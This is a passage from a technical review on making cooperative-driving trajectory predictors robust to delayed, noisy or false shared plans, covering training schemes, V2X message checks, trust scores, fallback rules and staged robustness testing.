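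The alteration may also be too easy to recognise. The car in the example has been moving 1 m every 0.1 seconds. At β = 0.5, its plan starts with steps of 0.5 m, but no car can halve its speed in a tenth of a second. The Ulm network processes past and future movement as one sequence, so it could learn to estimate β from this jump and undo the alteration. Learning this would not help with a real outdated plan, which usually starts near the car's current speed and diverges gradually. Simulating an error in acceleration avoids the jump. For example, subtracting ½ × 1 m/s² × *t*² from the recorded positions leaves the start of the plan intact and puts its end 4.5 m short.

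### Accuracy when nobody shares data

Strohbeck and colleagues compared their trained network, with no cooperative inputs, with a simpler baseline:

| | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate | Top-1 final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.734 | 1.137 | 11.3% | 3.242 |
| Ulm network, nothing shared | 0.715 | 1.093 | 10.4% | 3.092 |

The researchers credit the 4% reduction in minFDE to their training scheme, particularly the augmentation. However, the baseline also lacks the five processing steps for paths and trajectories. These steps have nothing to process in this test, so they probably contribute little directly, but they may have changed what the rest of the network learned. To separate the effects, the researchers would have had to train the full network once without cooperative data and once with unaltered recordings. They also don't report how much results varied between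 training runs, so some of the 4 cm difference may be due to chance.

The more important result for deployment is that learning to use cooperative inputs did not make the network perform worse without them. An ego vehicle can therefore use the same network on roads where no vehicles share data, without needing a second predictor.

### Paths of the wrong length

In a second experiment, Strohbeck and colleagues gave the network the target's own path and varied its scaling factor β, while the neighbours shared nothing. The error fell as β rose from 0.1 to 1, and fell slightly further when the paths were a little too long. Above about 1.7 the error rose slightly, which they attribute to straight extrapolations that do not follow the lanes. Wrongly scaled paths still gave better forecasts than no path.

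The paper's conclusion that the network can deal with inaccurate cooperative data is based only on tests with paths of the wrong length. Scaling a path changes only where it ends, so the 15 m path in the example correctly describes where the car will go but stops early. The researchers did not test a path along the wrong road or one shifted sideways into the next lane. The network did receive mistimed trajectories in training, but all the published scores with shared trajectories use β = 1.

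The most worrying omission from training is a car that turns when its path goes straight, because the target in training always followed its path, at least as far as the recording went. Suppose a car's path goes straight across a junction, but the car slows down in a way that is ten times as common before a turn. If 5% of such paths in training had been wrong because the car turned, the odds of a turn would be 10 × 0.05/0.95, or a probability of about 34%. If no path in training was wrong, a network that has learned this perfectly will give the turn a probability of zero, however clearly the car's movement points to it. Too many wrong paths would also do harm. If 20% were wrong, the probability of a turn would be 71%, and the network would often predict a turn when a driver was merely slowing down.

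### Leaving out whole sources

*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, November 2026) presents a driving system that is also trained with missing plans. The system combines a planner that uses only the ego vehicle's cameras with a separate neural predictor that uses shared data. The predictor receives the road users detected by the ego vehicle, roadside units and connected vehicles, along with the first two seconds of connected vehicles' plans. It is one of the few recent neural predictors that use plans broadcast by other vehicles. The system then uses the predictor's forecasts to choose among the planner's candidate manoeuvres.

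The researchers trained the predictor on simulated traffic and removed data at random:

- the ego vehicle's detections of a road user that another source also detected, with probability 0.5
- all detections from roadside units, with probability 0.2
- all detections and plans from connected vehicles, with probability 0.3
- an individual plan, with probability 0.5

If these draws are independent, the network receives a given plan about 35% of the time. Removing the ego vehicle's own detections is a useful addition to the Ulm scheme because it trains the network on road users that only another source detects.

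In 72 staged scenarios, the researchers hid every pedestrian from the ego vehicle's sensors while a roadside unit still reported them. The number of scenarios with a collision rose from 17 to 19, compared with a rise from 19 to 32 for CoDriving, a system that merges sensor features from several sources. The training may explain part of this difference, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

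A model that can cope without a data source can still benefit from having it. In simulated scenarios with several connected vehicles, 8 of 175 vehicles hit another vehicle when they exchanged messages, compared with 21 when they did not. The messages contained detections and an agreed order of priority as well as plans, so the figures do not show how much the plans contributed.

The system's risk estimates also became less reliable with fewer sources. Of the trial movements it rated as having no risk, 2.4% led to a collision when all sources were available and 7.1% when only the ego vehicle's detections were available. Training with missing data cannot reveal a road user that no remaining source has detected, so a planner should keep a larger safety margin in no-cooperation mode.

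CoSel also limits which plans the system accepts as fact. It accepts a moving vehicle's plan if the plan ends in a stop, because a vehicle can brake regardless of what others do. A plan that ends in motion may depend on others making room, so the system uses it only as an input to the predictor. This is safer than the Ulm design, which replaces its forecast for a vehicle with any trajectory that vehicle broadcasts. However, CoSel would still accept a false plan to stop. The researchers assumed ideal communication and did not test delays or position errors.

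### Retraining on noisy positions

The evidence on training is stronger for shared positions. Salehi and colleagues retrained the most and least robust of their five predictors, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE, on Argoverse 2 tracks with added sensing and V2X noise. They drew the standard deviation of the V2X noise at random between 0.1 and 2 m and changed nothing else about the networks or their training.

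They compared this with leaving the predictors unchanged and smoothing the target's track with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the current speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The table shows the largest increase in minADE, minFDE or miss rate relative to clean data.

| Predictor | V2X noise | Kalman filter | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo++ | 2 m | about 2.5 times | below about 1.2 times |
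| DeMo++ | 5 m | about 3 times | below about 1.5 times |
| Forecast-MAE | 2 m | about 4 times | below about 1.2 times |
| Forecast-MAE | 5 m | about 8 times | below about 1.5 times |

With 5 m of noise, Forecast-MAE had a minFDE of about 9.8 m with the filter and 1.8 m after retraining. The retrained networks had never received noise that large, so some of what they learned also applied beyond the training range.

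The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter, because its settings assumed position errors with a standard deviation of only 0.3 m. With these settings, a Kalman filter moves its estimate roughly halfway towards each new measurement, so 5 m of noise would still leave an error of about 3 m in each direction. A filter tuned for 5 m of noise could in principle reduce this to about 1 m. Salehi and colleagues chose the settings after trying several, but no single setting can suit every noise level. If senders reported their own accuracy, a receiver could adjust the filter for each of them. Nobody appears to have compared such a filter with retraining.

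It is unclear how much retraining reduces accuracy on clean data, if at all, because the paper reports no scores for the retrained networks without noise. In the closest condition it reports, sensing noise alone, the retrained networks' errors stayed within about 1.2 times the clean-data errors, whereas the original DeMo++ had a minADE 1.4 times as high. A vehicle's own measurements always contain some noise, so retraining would probably improve accuracy on the road even when the V2X data is good.

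These results may not hold for a constant position offset, because the noise in the test appears to change at every time step. The V2X noise model also applies only to position, so the networks may have learned to rely more on reported speed and heading, which would be a mistake if those were wrong too. The test included no plans, so it cannot show whether training on noisy plans would work as well.

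### Learned denoising

Developers can also train a separate network to clean the tracks before they reach the predictor. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NATRA*, train such a denoiser together with an existing predictor. The denoiser has three goals besides a more accurate forecast:

- Its output should contain as much information as possible about the true future and as little as possible about the noisy input.
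- It should be able to fill in positions that the researchers have hidden, so that it preserves the overall shape of the track.
- The forecast from the cleaned track should be more accurate than the forecast from the noisy one, by a set margin.

The third goal uses the penalty

max(0, error with cleaned track − error with noisy track + margin)

which is zero once the cleaned track wins by the margin.

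On Argoverse with heavy random noise (a standard deviation of 4, presumably in metres), the denoiser reduced the HiVT predictor's minFDE from 1.48 m to 1.37 m and the final error of its top-1 forecast from 6.22 m to 5.69 m. Smoothing with a moving average reduced minFDE only to 1.47 m, and smoothing with wavelets reduced it to 1.42 m.

All these versions were trained on noisy data, so the 7% gain in minFDE is in addition to any gain from noise training. Salehi and colleagues question whether separate denoisers are worth the extra computing time once a predictor has been trained on noise. The NATRA results suggest that denoising still helps modestly, at least for HiVT.

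The researchers also tested the denoiser on real noise, using the 10% of pedestrian tracks that deviated most from a smooth curve. It reduced one predictor's final error from 0.66 m to 0.54 m. But some of those pedestrians may really have changed direction abruptly, so the test may include unusual movement as well as measurement noise.

Denoising suits errors that make a track look unnatural. A plan to go straight on looks natural even if the driver is about to turn, so a denoiser would leave it unchanged.

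### Training against an attacker

Training on random noise prepares a network poorly for an attacker, who will look for the data error that does the most damage. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for that error in each scene by repeatedly adjusting the target's past positions, within a set limit, in the direction that most increases the forecast error. The network then learns to forecast the target's actual future path from the altered positions.

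Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, applied this to a predictor based on LaneGCN and limited the change to each position to 1 m. They also developed a version that learns labels for the target's behaviour, such as whether it is turning left or right, to help the network predict the correct manoeuvre under attack. The table gives the average forecast error on Argoverse. For the adversarial methods, the errors under attack are averages over networks trained on different types of attack.

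| Training | Error under attack (m) | Error without attack (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.17 | 1.43 |
| With random changes | 4.62 | 1.54 |
| Adversarial | 3.79 | 1.67 |
| Adversarial with behaviour labels | 3.51 | 1.75 |
| The same, mixed with clean scenes | 3.73 | 1.64 |

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 27% but raised the error without an attack by 17%. On the newer Argoverse 2 dataset, the error without an attack rose by 34%, from 0.79 m to 1.06 m. On the original Argoverse, adversarial training would lower the average error only if more than about 15% of targets were attackers. A developer might still use it, because a rare attack could cause a crash and a slightly less accurate forecast usually will not.

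The protection was also weaker against types of attack that the network had not trained on. For attacks that push the forecast forwards, training against attacks that push it sideways reduced the error from 3.59 m to only 3.01 m, while training against forward attacks reduced it to 1.64 m.

A cheaper defence can work without retraining. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, run the predictor on 20 copies of the target's track, each with different random noise, and average the forecasts:

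smoothed forecast = (1/20) × Σ forecast(track + noiseᵢ)

The averaging makes it harder for one carefully chosen change to have a large effect. One version added the noise to the vehicle's controls, such as acceleration, and used the resulting tracks. On recordings from German roundabouts, with attacks limited to 0.25 m, it reduced the ADAPT predictor's average error from 0.66 m to 0.54 m. It also slightly improved accuracy without an attack.

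For Trajectron++, adding noise directly to the positions reduced the error under attack from 4.99 m to 1.41 m but raised the error without an attack from 0.12 m to 0.34 m. When Schumann and colleagues also trained Trajectron++ with noise on the controls, the error was 0.49 m under attack and 0.38 m without an attack. An engineer would therefore have to test smoothing on the particular predictor. Averaging forecasts of different manoeuvres could also produce a forecast that no driver would follow.

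In *STEP* (2025), three of four predictors lost less accuracy under attack when trained on Argoverse 2, a large and varied dataset, than when trained on a smaller set of roundabout recordings.

All these attacks alter past movement, so an attacker has to drive the altered path for other vehicles' sensors to detect it. An attacker can send a false plan without driving it, so a limit of 1 m would make little sense. For training, it would make more sense to limit false plans to those that would pass the receiver's message checks. No study appears to have trained a predictor against false plans in this way.

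### Fusion that discounts misaligned data

A network can learn to give bad data less weight instead of correcting it. *Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with lidar features from the ego vehicle and a roadside unit. The network keeps the two sets of features separate until it plans the ego vehicle's trajectory, when an attention mechanism sets the weight of each feature. The researchers compared it with CoDriving, which merges the features earlier. The table shows the average error of the ego vehicle's planned trajectory relative to the recorded one.

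| Condition | CoDriving (m) | Defer to Plan (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.618 | 0.599 |
| Position noise of 0.6 | 0.652 | 0.623 |
| Delay of 0.6 s | 0.635 | 0.613 |

Position noise increased the error by 5.5% for CoDriving and 4.0% for the new network, a difference of about 1 cm. Delayed data increased it by 2.8% and 2.3%, respectively. The researchers attribute the new network's smaller increases to it giving less weight to misaligned roadside features, but they do not report how the weights changed. The network also discards 90% of the roadside feature channels early on, so it may simply depend less on roadside data.

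The idea could still suit shared plans, because some messages deserve more trust than others. The Ulm network already has part of the mechanism, since it uses attention to weight the connections between a plan and nearby road users. But to discount an unreliable plan, it needs additional inputs that indicate reliability, such as the message's age, the sender's stated confidence and how closely the sender followed its previous plans. It would also need training examples in which signs of unreliability accompanied larger errors.

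### Matching the training to the error

The table combines these methods into a training recipe. Combinations marked "Synthesis" follow from the evidence on errors and training, but no study described here has tested them with a predictor. In every case, only the inputs change, and the network still learns to forecast the recorded future.

| Input error | Change to the training data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
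| Missing path or plan | Withhold inputs at random, and withhold all of them in a sizeable share of scenes | Random withholding tested with shared paths and plans. Larger share of empty scenes is a synthesis |
| Late message | Use the timestamp to read the plan from the correct point, then shift it by a small random clock error, such as up to 0.05 s | Synthesis |
| Plan revised after sending | Add an acceleration error that starts at the time of sending | Synthesis |
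| Right route, wrong speed | Scale the future by β, with most values near 1 | Ulm network trained with β from 0 to 2, but tested only on path length. Narrower range is a synthesis |
| Wrong route | Replace a few per cent of paths with another route that the map allows | Synthesis |
| Position error that changes at each step | Add independent noise to each past position, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 m | Tested with shared positions |
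| Constant or drifting position error | Shift all of a sender's data by the same amount, and let the shift drift slowly | Synthesis |
| Wrong heading | Rotate the plan around the sender by a degree or so | Synthesis |
| Plan that ends too early | Cut off the end and flag the missing steps | Synthesis |
| Deliberately false plan | Search for the most harmful plan that would pass the receiver's checks | Adversarial training tested with past movement, not with plans |

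One of the controllers that Gupta and colleagues tested corrects for the delay in late messages before the data reaches the network. This is simpler than training the network to make the correction, and training then only has to cover differences between clocks.

A position shift applied in training should depend on how the data arrived. If the sender's past track and plan both came by radio, they should shift by the same amount. If the ego vehicle tracked the sender with its own sensors, only the plan should shift, so that the network learns to handle a plan that starts beside the sender.

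The error rates in the training data matter as much as the types of error. If most plans in training are badly wrong, the network will learn to ignore plans, and if nearly all are perfect, it will rely on them too heavily. Until someone measures how far real vehicles depart from their broadcast plans, developers can only guess these rates. Keeping a large share of accurate plans and training several versions of the network with different error rates would be sensible.

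Most of these changes start from a recorded future, so the altered plan still reflects what other drivers later did. To reduce this hindsight, a predictor could forecast the sender's motion using only data from before the plan was sent, and that forecast could serve as the plan. Co-MTP already trains on forecasts made by a roadside unit, so the approach is practical. But if the forecast uses only data the receiver already has, it adds no information about the sender's intentions, and the network may learn to ignore it. Choosing the candidate forecast closest to what the sender did would restore some of that information, but would also reintroduce some hindsight.

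## Checking shared data on the road and falling back

Training prepares a network for the errors in its training data, but vehicles on the road will also receive errors that nobody simulated. In the Ulm network's training, for example, no target left the route it had broadcast. Training also does not help when a broadcast trajectory goes straight to the planner, as in the Ulm design. The receiver therefore has to check messages before using them.

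A valid digital signature does not show that a message's content is true. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, point out that an attacker inside the network already has valid keys. A car with a faulty satellite receiver will also put valid signatures on the wrong positions it sends.

### What the standards cover

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) uses "misbehaviour" for both faults and attacks. It sorts checks into five classes, according to what they compare a message with:

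1. plausible values for the message's own contents
2. earlier messages of the same type from the same sender
3. the receiver's knowledge of its surroundings, such as a map
4. the receiver's own sensors
5. messages of other types or from other senders

An annex gives 36 example checks for Cooperative Awareness Messages (CAMs). None of them concerns the optional container for the sender's predicted path.

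Standards cover manoeuvre messages even less. In 2022, Monteuuis and colleagues found that no standard specified checks for them, and expected a later ETSI version to add some. The January 2026 version defines reports about CAMs, hazard warnings and Basic Safety Messages, and reports not tied to any application, but still none for manoeuvre messages. Its format for Basic Safety Messages comes from SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024).

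Reporting would not immediately protect the receiving vehicle. The vehicle uploads its report to a central authority when it has a connection, and the authority may later revoke the sender's certificate. ETSI leaves the vehicle's reaction out of scope, so the manufacturer has to decide what the vehicle does in the meantime.

For the eight of their 16 attacks that they rated as high-risk, Monteuuis and colleagues suggest defences that need different kinds of information:

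| High-risk attacks | What the receiver needs to detect them |
|---|---|
| Overlapping manoeuvres in one request; a manoeuvre that blocks others for more than a minute | The message itself |
| A maximum speed far too high; a minimum speed far too low | A map or the speed of surrounding traffic |
| Manoeuvres negotiated between invented vehicles; a message overloaded with invented participants | A camera |
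| Refusing every request; not answering requests | The sender's behaviour over time |

The check for overlapping manoeuvres would miss the attack described earlier, in which each victim receives a separate request.

A search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no detector tested on shared plans. The checks below therefore mostly adapt methods developed for other messages.

### Signature and age

After verifying the signature, the receiver should check the message's timestamp. ETSI gives example checks for hazard warnings that flag messages dated in the future or past their expiry time, and the same checks would work for plans. The time field in a CAM counts milliseconds and restarts after 65,536, so if an attacker recorded a CAM and replayed it about 66 seconds later, this field would make it look new. The generation time in the signed header would reveal the replay.

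The age at which a receiver should distrust a plan depends on how often the sender transmits. Under the Tracking Trajectories rule with a maximum interval of one second, a gap of much more than a second between messages means at least one message is missing, perhaps the one that announced a change. If the maximum interval were nine seconds, the same gap would be normal. The receiver therefore needs to know the sender's maximum interval.

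### Time alignment

A late plan can still be useful if the receiver reads it from the right point. Gupta and colleagues do this by shifting the index of the plan's points. For step *i* of its own calculation, the receiver uses point *p* of the plan:

*p* = *i* + γ, where γ = whole steps in |receiver's time − sender's time| / Δt

Δt is the time between steps. The plans in their study had 32 points 0.5 seconds apart, so a two-second delay shifts the index by four and leaves 14 seconds of plan.

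Shifting by whole steps is coarse. If the receiver rounds down, a delay of 0.4 seconds causes no shift, and a car at 15 m/s is 6 m from its assumed position. Interpolating between points would avoid this. The formula also uses the absolute time difference, so a plan dated half a second in the future is handled as if it were half a second old. A receiver should treat this as a clock fault.

The researchers tested the method in the car-following experiment described earlier, which put a real car into simulated traffic (a vehicle-in-the-loop test). They first flooded a roadside unit with messages to measure the resulting delays. They then reproduced such delays in 13 scenarios, each run with two and with three vehicles, to compare three controllers. The percentages show how much each controller's behaviour changed compared with the same controller when there was no attack.

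| Controller | Trials with a collision | Error in matching speed | Gap to the vehicle ahead | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives only the current state | 7 with two vehicles, 7 with three | −9% to +93% | −44% to −3% | +13% to +102% |
| Receives the plan, no realignment | 0 | 0% to +5% | 0% to +3% | +3% to +76% |
| Receives the plan and realigns it | 0 | −15% to +1% | −22% to 0% | +9% to +109% |

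Most of the collisions occurred with delays above about one second. Sharing the plan clearly helped, but the study does not show that realigning it prevented any collisions, because the controller without realignment also had none. Gupta and colleagues describe the realigning controller as more cautious, but its gap shrank by up to 22% while the other controller's hardly changed. They do not report the gaps in metres, so it is unclear which controller kept the greater distance.

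Following a car is also an easy test. If the follower treats a delayed plan as current, it places the leading car behind its true position and so stays farther back. The same mistake would be dangerous if the ego vehicle were merging in front of the sender, because with a two-second delay, a sender approaching at 15 m/s would be 30 m closer than the ego vehicle assumed.

The study tested a car-following controller, not a learned predictor. The simulated attacker could delay messages but not change their contents or timestamps, so every plan was authentic.

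### The map and physical limits

A receiver can check every point of a plan against the map and the laws of motion. The distances between points give the planned speed, and changes in speed give the acceleration. In a bend of radius *r*, the sideways acceleration is *v*²/*r*. A plan to take a bend of 10 m radius at 15 m/s would need 22.5 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the car could not follow it. The plan should also start close to the sender's current position and speed.

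Map checks need some tolerance for position errors. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) checks the past positions that vehicles submit to roadside units, and treats a track as suspicious if fewer than 90% of its points lie within the road. For a plan of 30 points, this rule would allow three points outside the road, and if those were the last three, they could be the start of an impossible turn. A limit on how far any point may lie outside the road would suit plans better.

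Some unusual plans are genuine. Monteuuis and colleagues note that an ambulance may have to exceed the speed limit, and a car passing roadworks may cross a line that the map marks as the road's edge. An automated vehicle should therefore have less confidence in a shared plan that breaks a traffic rule or contradicts the map, and reject one that is physically impossible.

Adding another test that rejects any plan to which the predictor assigns a low probability would discard many of the most useful plans. In the Ulm experiments, the target's path helped most where it supplied a manoeuvre that was not among the network's own candidates.

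### Comparing the plan with observed motion

If the ego vehicle's sensors can detect the sender, the receiver can check whether the sender is following its plan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a standard test for deciding whether a new detection fits an existing track, which also works here. The receiver squares the gap between the measured and the planned position and divides it by the variance it would expect from measurement errors alone:

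normalised squared gap = (measured position − planned position)² / σ²

If the result exceeds a limit from the chi-square distribution, the receiver gives the data less weight or rejects it.

Suppose a car broadcasts a plan to continue at 15 m/s, then brakes at 1 m/s² without sending an update. After *t* seconds, it is ½*t*² metres behind its plan. For illustration, assume that the standard deviation of the position error is 0.3 m for the radar and 0.4 m for the sender's own position, which combine to σ = 0.5 m. The table shows when the gap reaches the limit, ignoring noise, and how often an honest sender would fail the test if the receiver ran it ten times a second and the errors were independent.

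| Honest checks that fail | Limit on the squared gap | Limit in metres | Braking car reaches it after | False alarms per honest sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.84 | 0.98 | 1.4 s | one every 2 s |
| 1% | 6.63 | 1.29 | 1.6 s | one every 10 s |
| 0.1% | 10.8 | 1.65 | 1.8 s | one every 100 s |
| 0.01% | 15.1 | 1.95 | 2.0 s | one every 17 min |

With ten senders nearby, a limit of 1.29 m would produce about one false alarm a second. Raising the limit to 1.95 m makes false alarms a hundred times rarer and delays detection by less than 0.4 seconds. That delay is usually acceptable, though at 2.0 seconds the planner has already been using a wrong plan for some time. If it continued for three more seconds, the error would grow to about 12 m.

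In practice, the errors are not independent. If a sender's satellite position is off by 2 m, it will fail nearly every check even if it follows its plan perfectly. The receiver can avoid this by measuring the gap between the planned and observed positions when the plan begins, then checking only how much that gap changes. It should still check the initial gap, because a large one could mean that the plan belongs to another car.

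Comparing speeds detects braking sooner. Radar measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, and a constant position error does not affect the planned speed. If the difference between measured and planned speed is assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the strictest limit in the table corresponds to a difference of 0.78 m/s, which the braking car reaches in 0.8 seconds.

Frequent updates can hide a persistent error. If a car always drives 5% slower than its plans and sends a new plan every second from its current position, it never falls more than 0.75 m behind the latest one. The receiver should therefore keep older plans and record how well each predicted the sender's position, for example three seconds ahead. An honest sender will sometimes change its plan for good reason, so the average over several plans is more informative than any single failure.

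Even if a car's motion has matched its shared plan perfectly so far, the rest of the plan may still be false. Suppose a car approaching a junction at 15 m/s shares a plan to stop there by braking at 3 m/s². It needs 37.5 m to stop, so until it is that close to the junction, it moves exactly like a car that is not going to stop. An ego vehicle planning to pull out in front of the car should wait until the car has visibly slowed, or make sure that it can still stop itself.

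### Other senders and trust scores

When the ego vehicle cannot see the sender, other vehicles or roadside sensors may be able to. Several systems combine such observations into a trust score for each sender. In Hallyburton and Pajic's MATE, each sender shares the objects it tracks and the area it can see. Where fields of view overlap, MATE checks whether the sender reports the objects it should be able to see. It estimates the visible area from lidar measurements, so that it does not penalise a sender for missing a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry.

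The score comes from two running totals, α for agreement and β for disagreement:

trust = α / (α + β)

α increases by *c* × *v*, and β by *w* × *c* × (1 − *v*)

Here *v* measures how well the report agrees with the others, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the confidence in that comparison. For clearly negative evidence, *w* is greater than 1, so senders lose trust faster than they gain it. If a sender starts with α = β = 1 and agrees fully ten times, its trust rises from 0.5 to 0.92. One full contradiction with *w* = 5 then reduces it to 0.65.

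A sender can exploit this by hiding one lie among many correct reports. In this simplified example, if it reports 20 objects correctly and invents one in every message, its trust settles at about 0.8. To address this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose SABER in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*. SABER looks for repeated contradictions about the same nearby object, keeps a separate score for each such object and uses the lowest score to limit the sender's overall trust. They compared SABER with MATE in simulated scenes with three to five vehicles, one of which hid or invented a single object over ten time steps.

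| | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Honest senders flagged before any attack | 22–23% | 0.6–1.5% |
| Attackers flagged after hiding an object | 97% | 90% |
| Attackers flagged after inventing an object | 11% | 100% |

Flagging more than a fifth of honest senders would be harmful if the receiver then discarded their plans. If the success rate in the lane-change simulation by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues fell in proportion to the share of plans lost, discarding 22% of plans would reduce it from 85% to about 79%, while discarding 1.5% would hardly change it.

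SABER needs other vehicles that can see the same object. If only one honest vehicle sees it, SABER may be unable to tell which of two conflicting reports is false. Attacks lasting one or two time steps may end before the score falls. Vehicles may also have little time to build trust. In the synthetic data for *TruPercept* (2019), an earlier trust system, they stayed near each other for only about 15 seconds on average.

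Observers can also be wrong. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes a trust score for hazard reports, which penalizes a disagreement less if the observer may have misperceived the scene. The system built on it can abstain when the evidence does not support a decision. Abstaining would also be useful for shared plans, because many will be neither confirmed nor contradicted when the planner needs them.

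All these systems check reports about the present. Other vehicles can confirm that a sender exists and where it is, but not what it intends to do. A trust score for plans would have to be based on how closely the sender followed its earlier plans, and a sender with a perfect record could still send a false plan in a critical situation.

Conflicting plans are also weak evidence of dishonesty, since two cars can sincerely plan to occupy the same place at the same time. At least one plan will have to change, so the receiver should treat both as uncertain until one car yields.

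### Rejecting data or letting the network weight it

A receiver can reject suspicious data outright or pass it to a network that has learned to give unreliable data less weight. The best evidence against rejection comes from Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*. They added heavy random noise to the sensor features that one vehicle shared in a simulated dataset, and measured how accurately the receiver detected road users.

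| Condition | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| All senders honest | 94.8% |
| One sender corrupted, no defence | 94.1% |
| Corrupted sender removed | 93.9% |
| Trust filter based on the roadside unit's view | 81.5% |
| Trust filter based on the ego vehicle's view | 73.7% |
| Ego vehicle alone | 88.4% |

Both filters did far more harm than the corrupted sender because they mostly suppressed data from honest senders. They left the receiver less accurate than it would have been with no cooperation.

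This result probably does not apply to shared plans. The network could tolerate the corrupted sender because several others saw the same objects, but a vehicle's plan can come only from that vehicle. The noise was also random, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed to fool the detector might do more harm.

Networks do not always discount bad data by themselves, either. The camera-based detector described earlier did far worse with shared positions that were off by 2 m than with no shared positions, so rejecting them all would have been much better.

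It is probably best to reject data only when it is clearly wrong, such as an expired message, an impossible movement or a plan that has repeatedly conflicted with the ego vehicle's own sensor data. The network can weight the rest if it receives each message's age and check results as inputs and was trained with them. The simulated merges by Chahine and colleagues support checking messages over trusting or rejecting them all, since the planner that checked them had the fewest risky merges overall.

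### Fallback rules

The table lists rules for a receiver based on these checks. The rules are a synthesis, and no study described here has tested them together with a predictor.

| Result of the checks | Response |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature, expired message or impossible movement | Discard the message and forecast the sender from its observed motion |
| Late plan with a valid timestamp | Realign it and use what remains |
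| Plan shorter than the forecast period | Let the predictor forecast the rest |
| Plan contradicts the map or a traffic rule | Keep it as one possibility beside the predictor's own candidates |
| Sender departs from its plan | Discard the plan, and accept new ones only after the sender has followed them for a few seconds |
| Nobody else can see the sender | Let the plan make the ego vehicle more cautious, but not less |
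| Many senders appear to be wrong in the same way | Suspect the ego vehicle's own clock or position, and switch to no-cooperation mode |

The rule for plans that run out differs from the assumption Gupta and colleagues used for car following, which is that the sender will stop. That assumption could be fatal if the ego vehicle is about to pull out in front of the sender.

Under the rule for unseen senders, a false plan could still make the ego vehicle brake for a car that does not exist, but it could not make the ego vehicle treat an occupied lane as free. Unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the ego vehicle should respond gently, for example by easing off the accelerator early.

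The checks also need a fallback, because they depend on data that may be missing. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026) describes one for checking a trajectory that a remote computer has planned for the vehicle. The vehicle first checks the trajectory against the road users it is tracking. If the list of tracks is missing or contains false data, it uses individual sensor detections, and if that check fails too, it uses a grid map of its surroundings. A receiver could check other vehicles' plans in a similar order.

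In no-cooperation mode, the ego vehicle can keep running the same predictor, but the planner has to allow for less certain forecasts and for road users that only other vehicles could see. The vehicle therefore has to drive more slowly near blind corners and leave larger gaps when merging.

Losing a shared plan is most dangerous halfway through a manoeuvre that depends on it. In the braking example, the position check took up to two seconds to detect the false plan, by which time the ego vehicle could already be partly in the other lane. Before relying on a shared plan, the planner should therefore check that the vehicle could still brake or return to its lane if the plan proved false at any point, including during the time it would take to detect this.

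## Testing robustness before road deployment

To keep an escape route open, a planner needs to know how far a false plan can distort the forecast and how quickly the checks will detect it. Developers can measure both in four stages, each slower and more realistic than the one before:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption sweeps on recorded traffic | How each type and size of error changes the forecast, over many thousands of scenes | Whether the change leads to danger, since nobody in a recording reacts to the ego vehicle |
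| Closed-loop simulation | Whether wrong forecasts cause collisions or unnecessary braking | How real drivers and radios behave |
| Real radios and a real vehicle on a test track | Actual delays, losses, clock errors and computing times | Rare events, because each run takes minutes |
| Recording forecasts on public roads without acting on them | Which errors real senders make, and how often | What would have happened if the vehicle had acted on the forecasts |

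When a fault appears in a later stage, developers should add it to the earlier ones, where they can repeat it thousands of times.

### Choosing realistic errors

In a corruption sweep, the predictor forecasts the same recorded scenes many times with different errors added to its inputs. The results are only useful if the errors resemble real ones. Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, criticise earlier tests for adding random noise without justifying its size. The researchers, from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, instead chose three faults that they had seen when running predictors in a real vehicle:

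- The map is missing.
- The vehicle detects a road user late, so the predictor has one observation instead of a second of past movement.
- The road user's measured heading is wrong. The errors in the vehicle had been larger than expected, and the benchmark uses an extreme value of 90°.

All three concern the vehicle's own data but have counterparts in shared data. For example, a connected car that has just come into radio range has no history either.

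The researchers applied each fault to about 64,000 road users from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and predicted their paths over the next eight seconds. They then retrained the networks on a mix of clean and faulty data. The table shows the minADE in metres for two networks that use the map and surrounding traffic.

| Fault | MotionCNN | MultiPath++ | MotionCNN, retrained | MultiPath++, retrained |
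|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.34–1.45 | 1.28–1.56 |
| Missing map | 2.93 | 2.30 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| Late detection | 3.96 | 2.49 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| Wrong heading | 18.74 | 20.70 | 1.46 | 1.31 |

With the wrong heading, both networks did much worse than a forecast that assumes constant velocity, which had an error of 8.83 m. A sweep should include a simple forecast like this to show when a network predicts less accurately than a method that doesn't need one.

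Retraining helped in most cases, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers trained a separate network for each fault and tested it only on that fault. The heading error was also always 90°, so a network could learn to recognise a scene turned by that angle and turn it back, which would not help with an error of 40°. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that an unforeseen fault could make the forecasts erratic again.

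Developers should reserve some types of error for testing. For example, a network trained on positions that jitter could be tested on positions with a constant offset, and one trained on plans with the wrong speed could be tested on plans with the wrong route.

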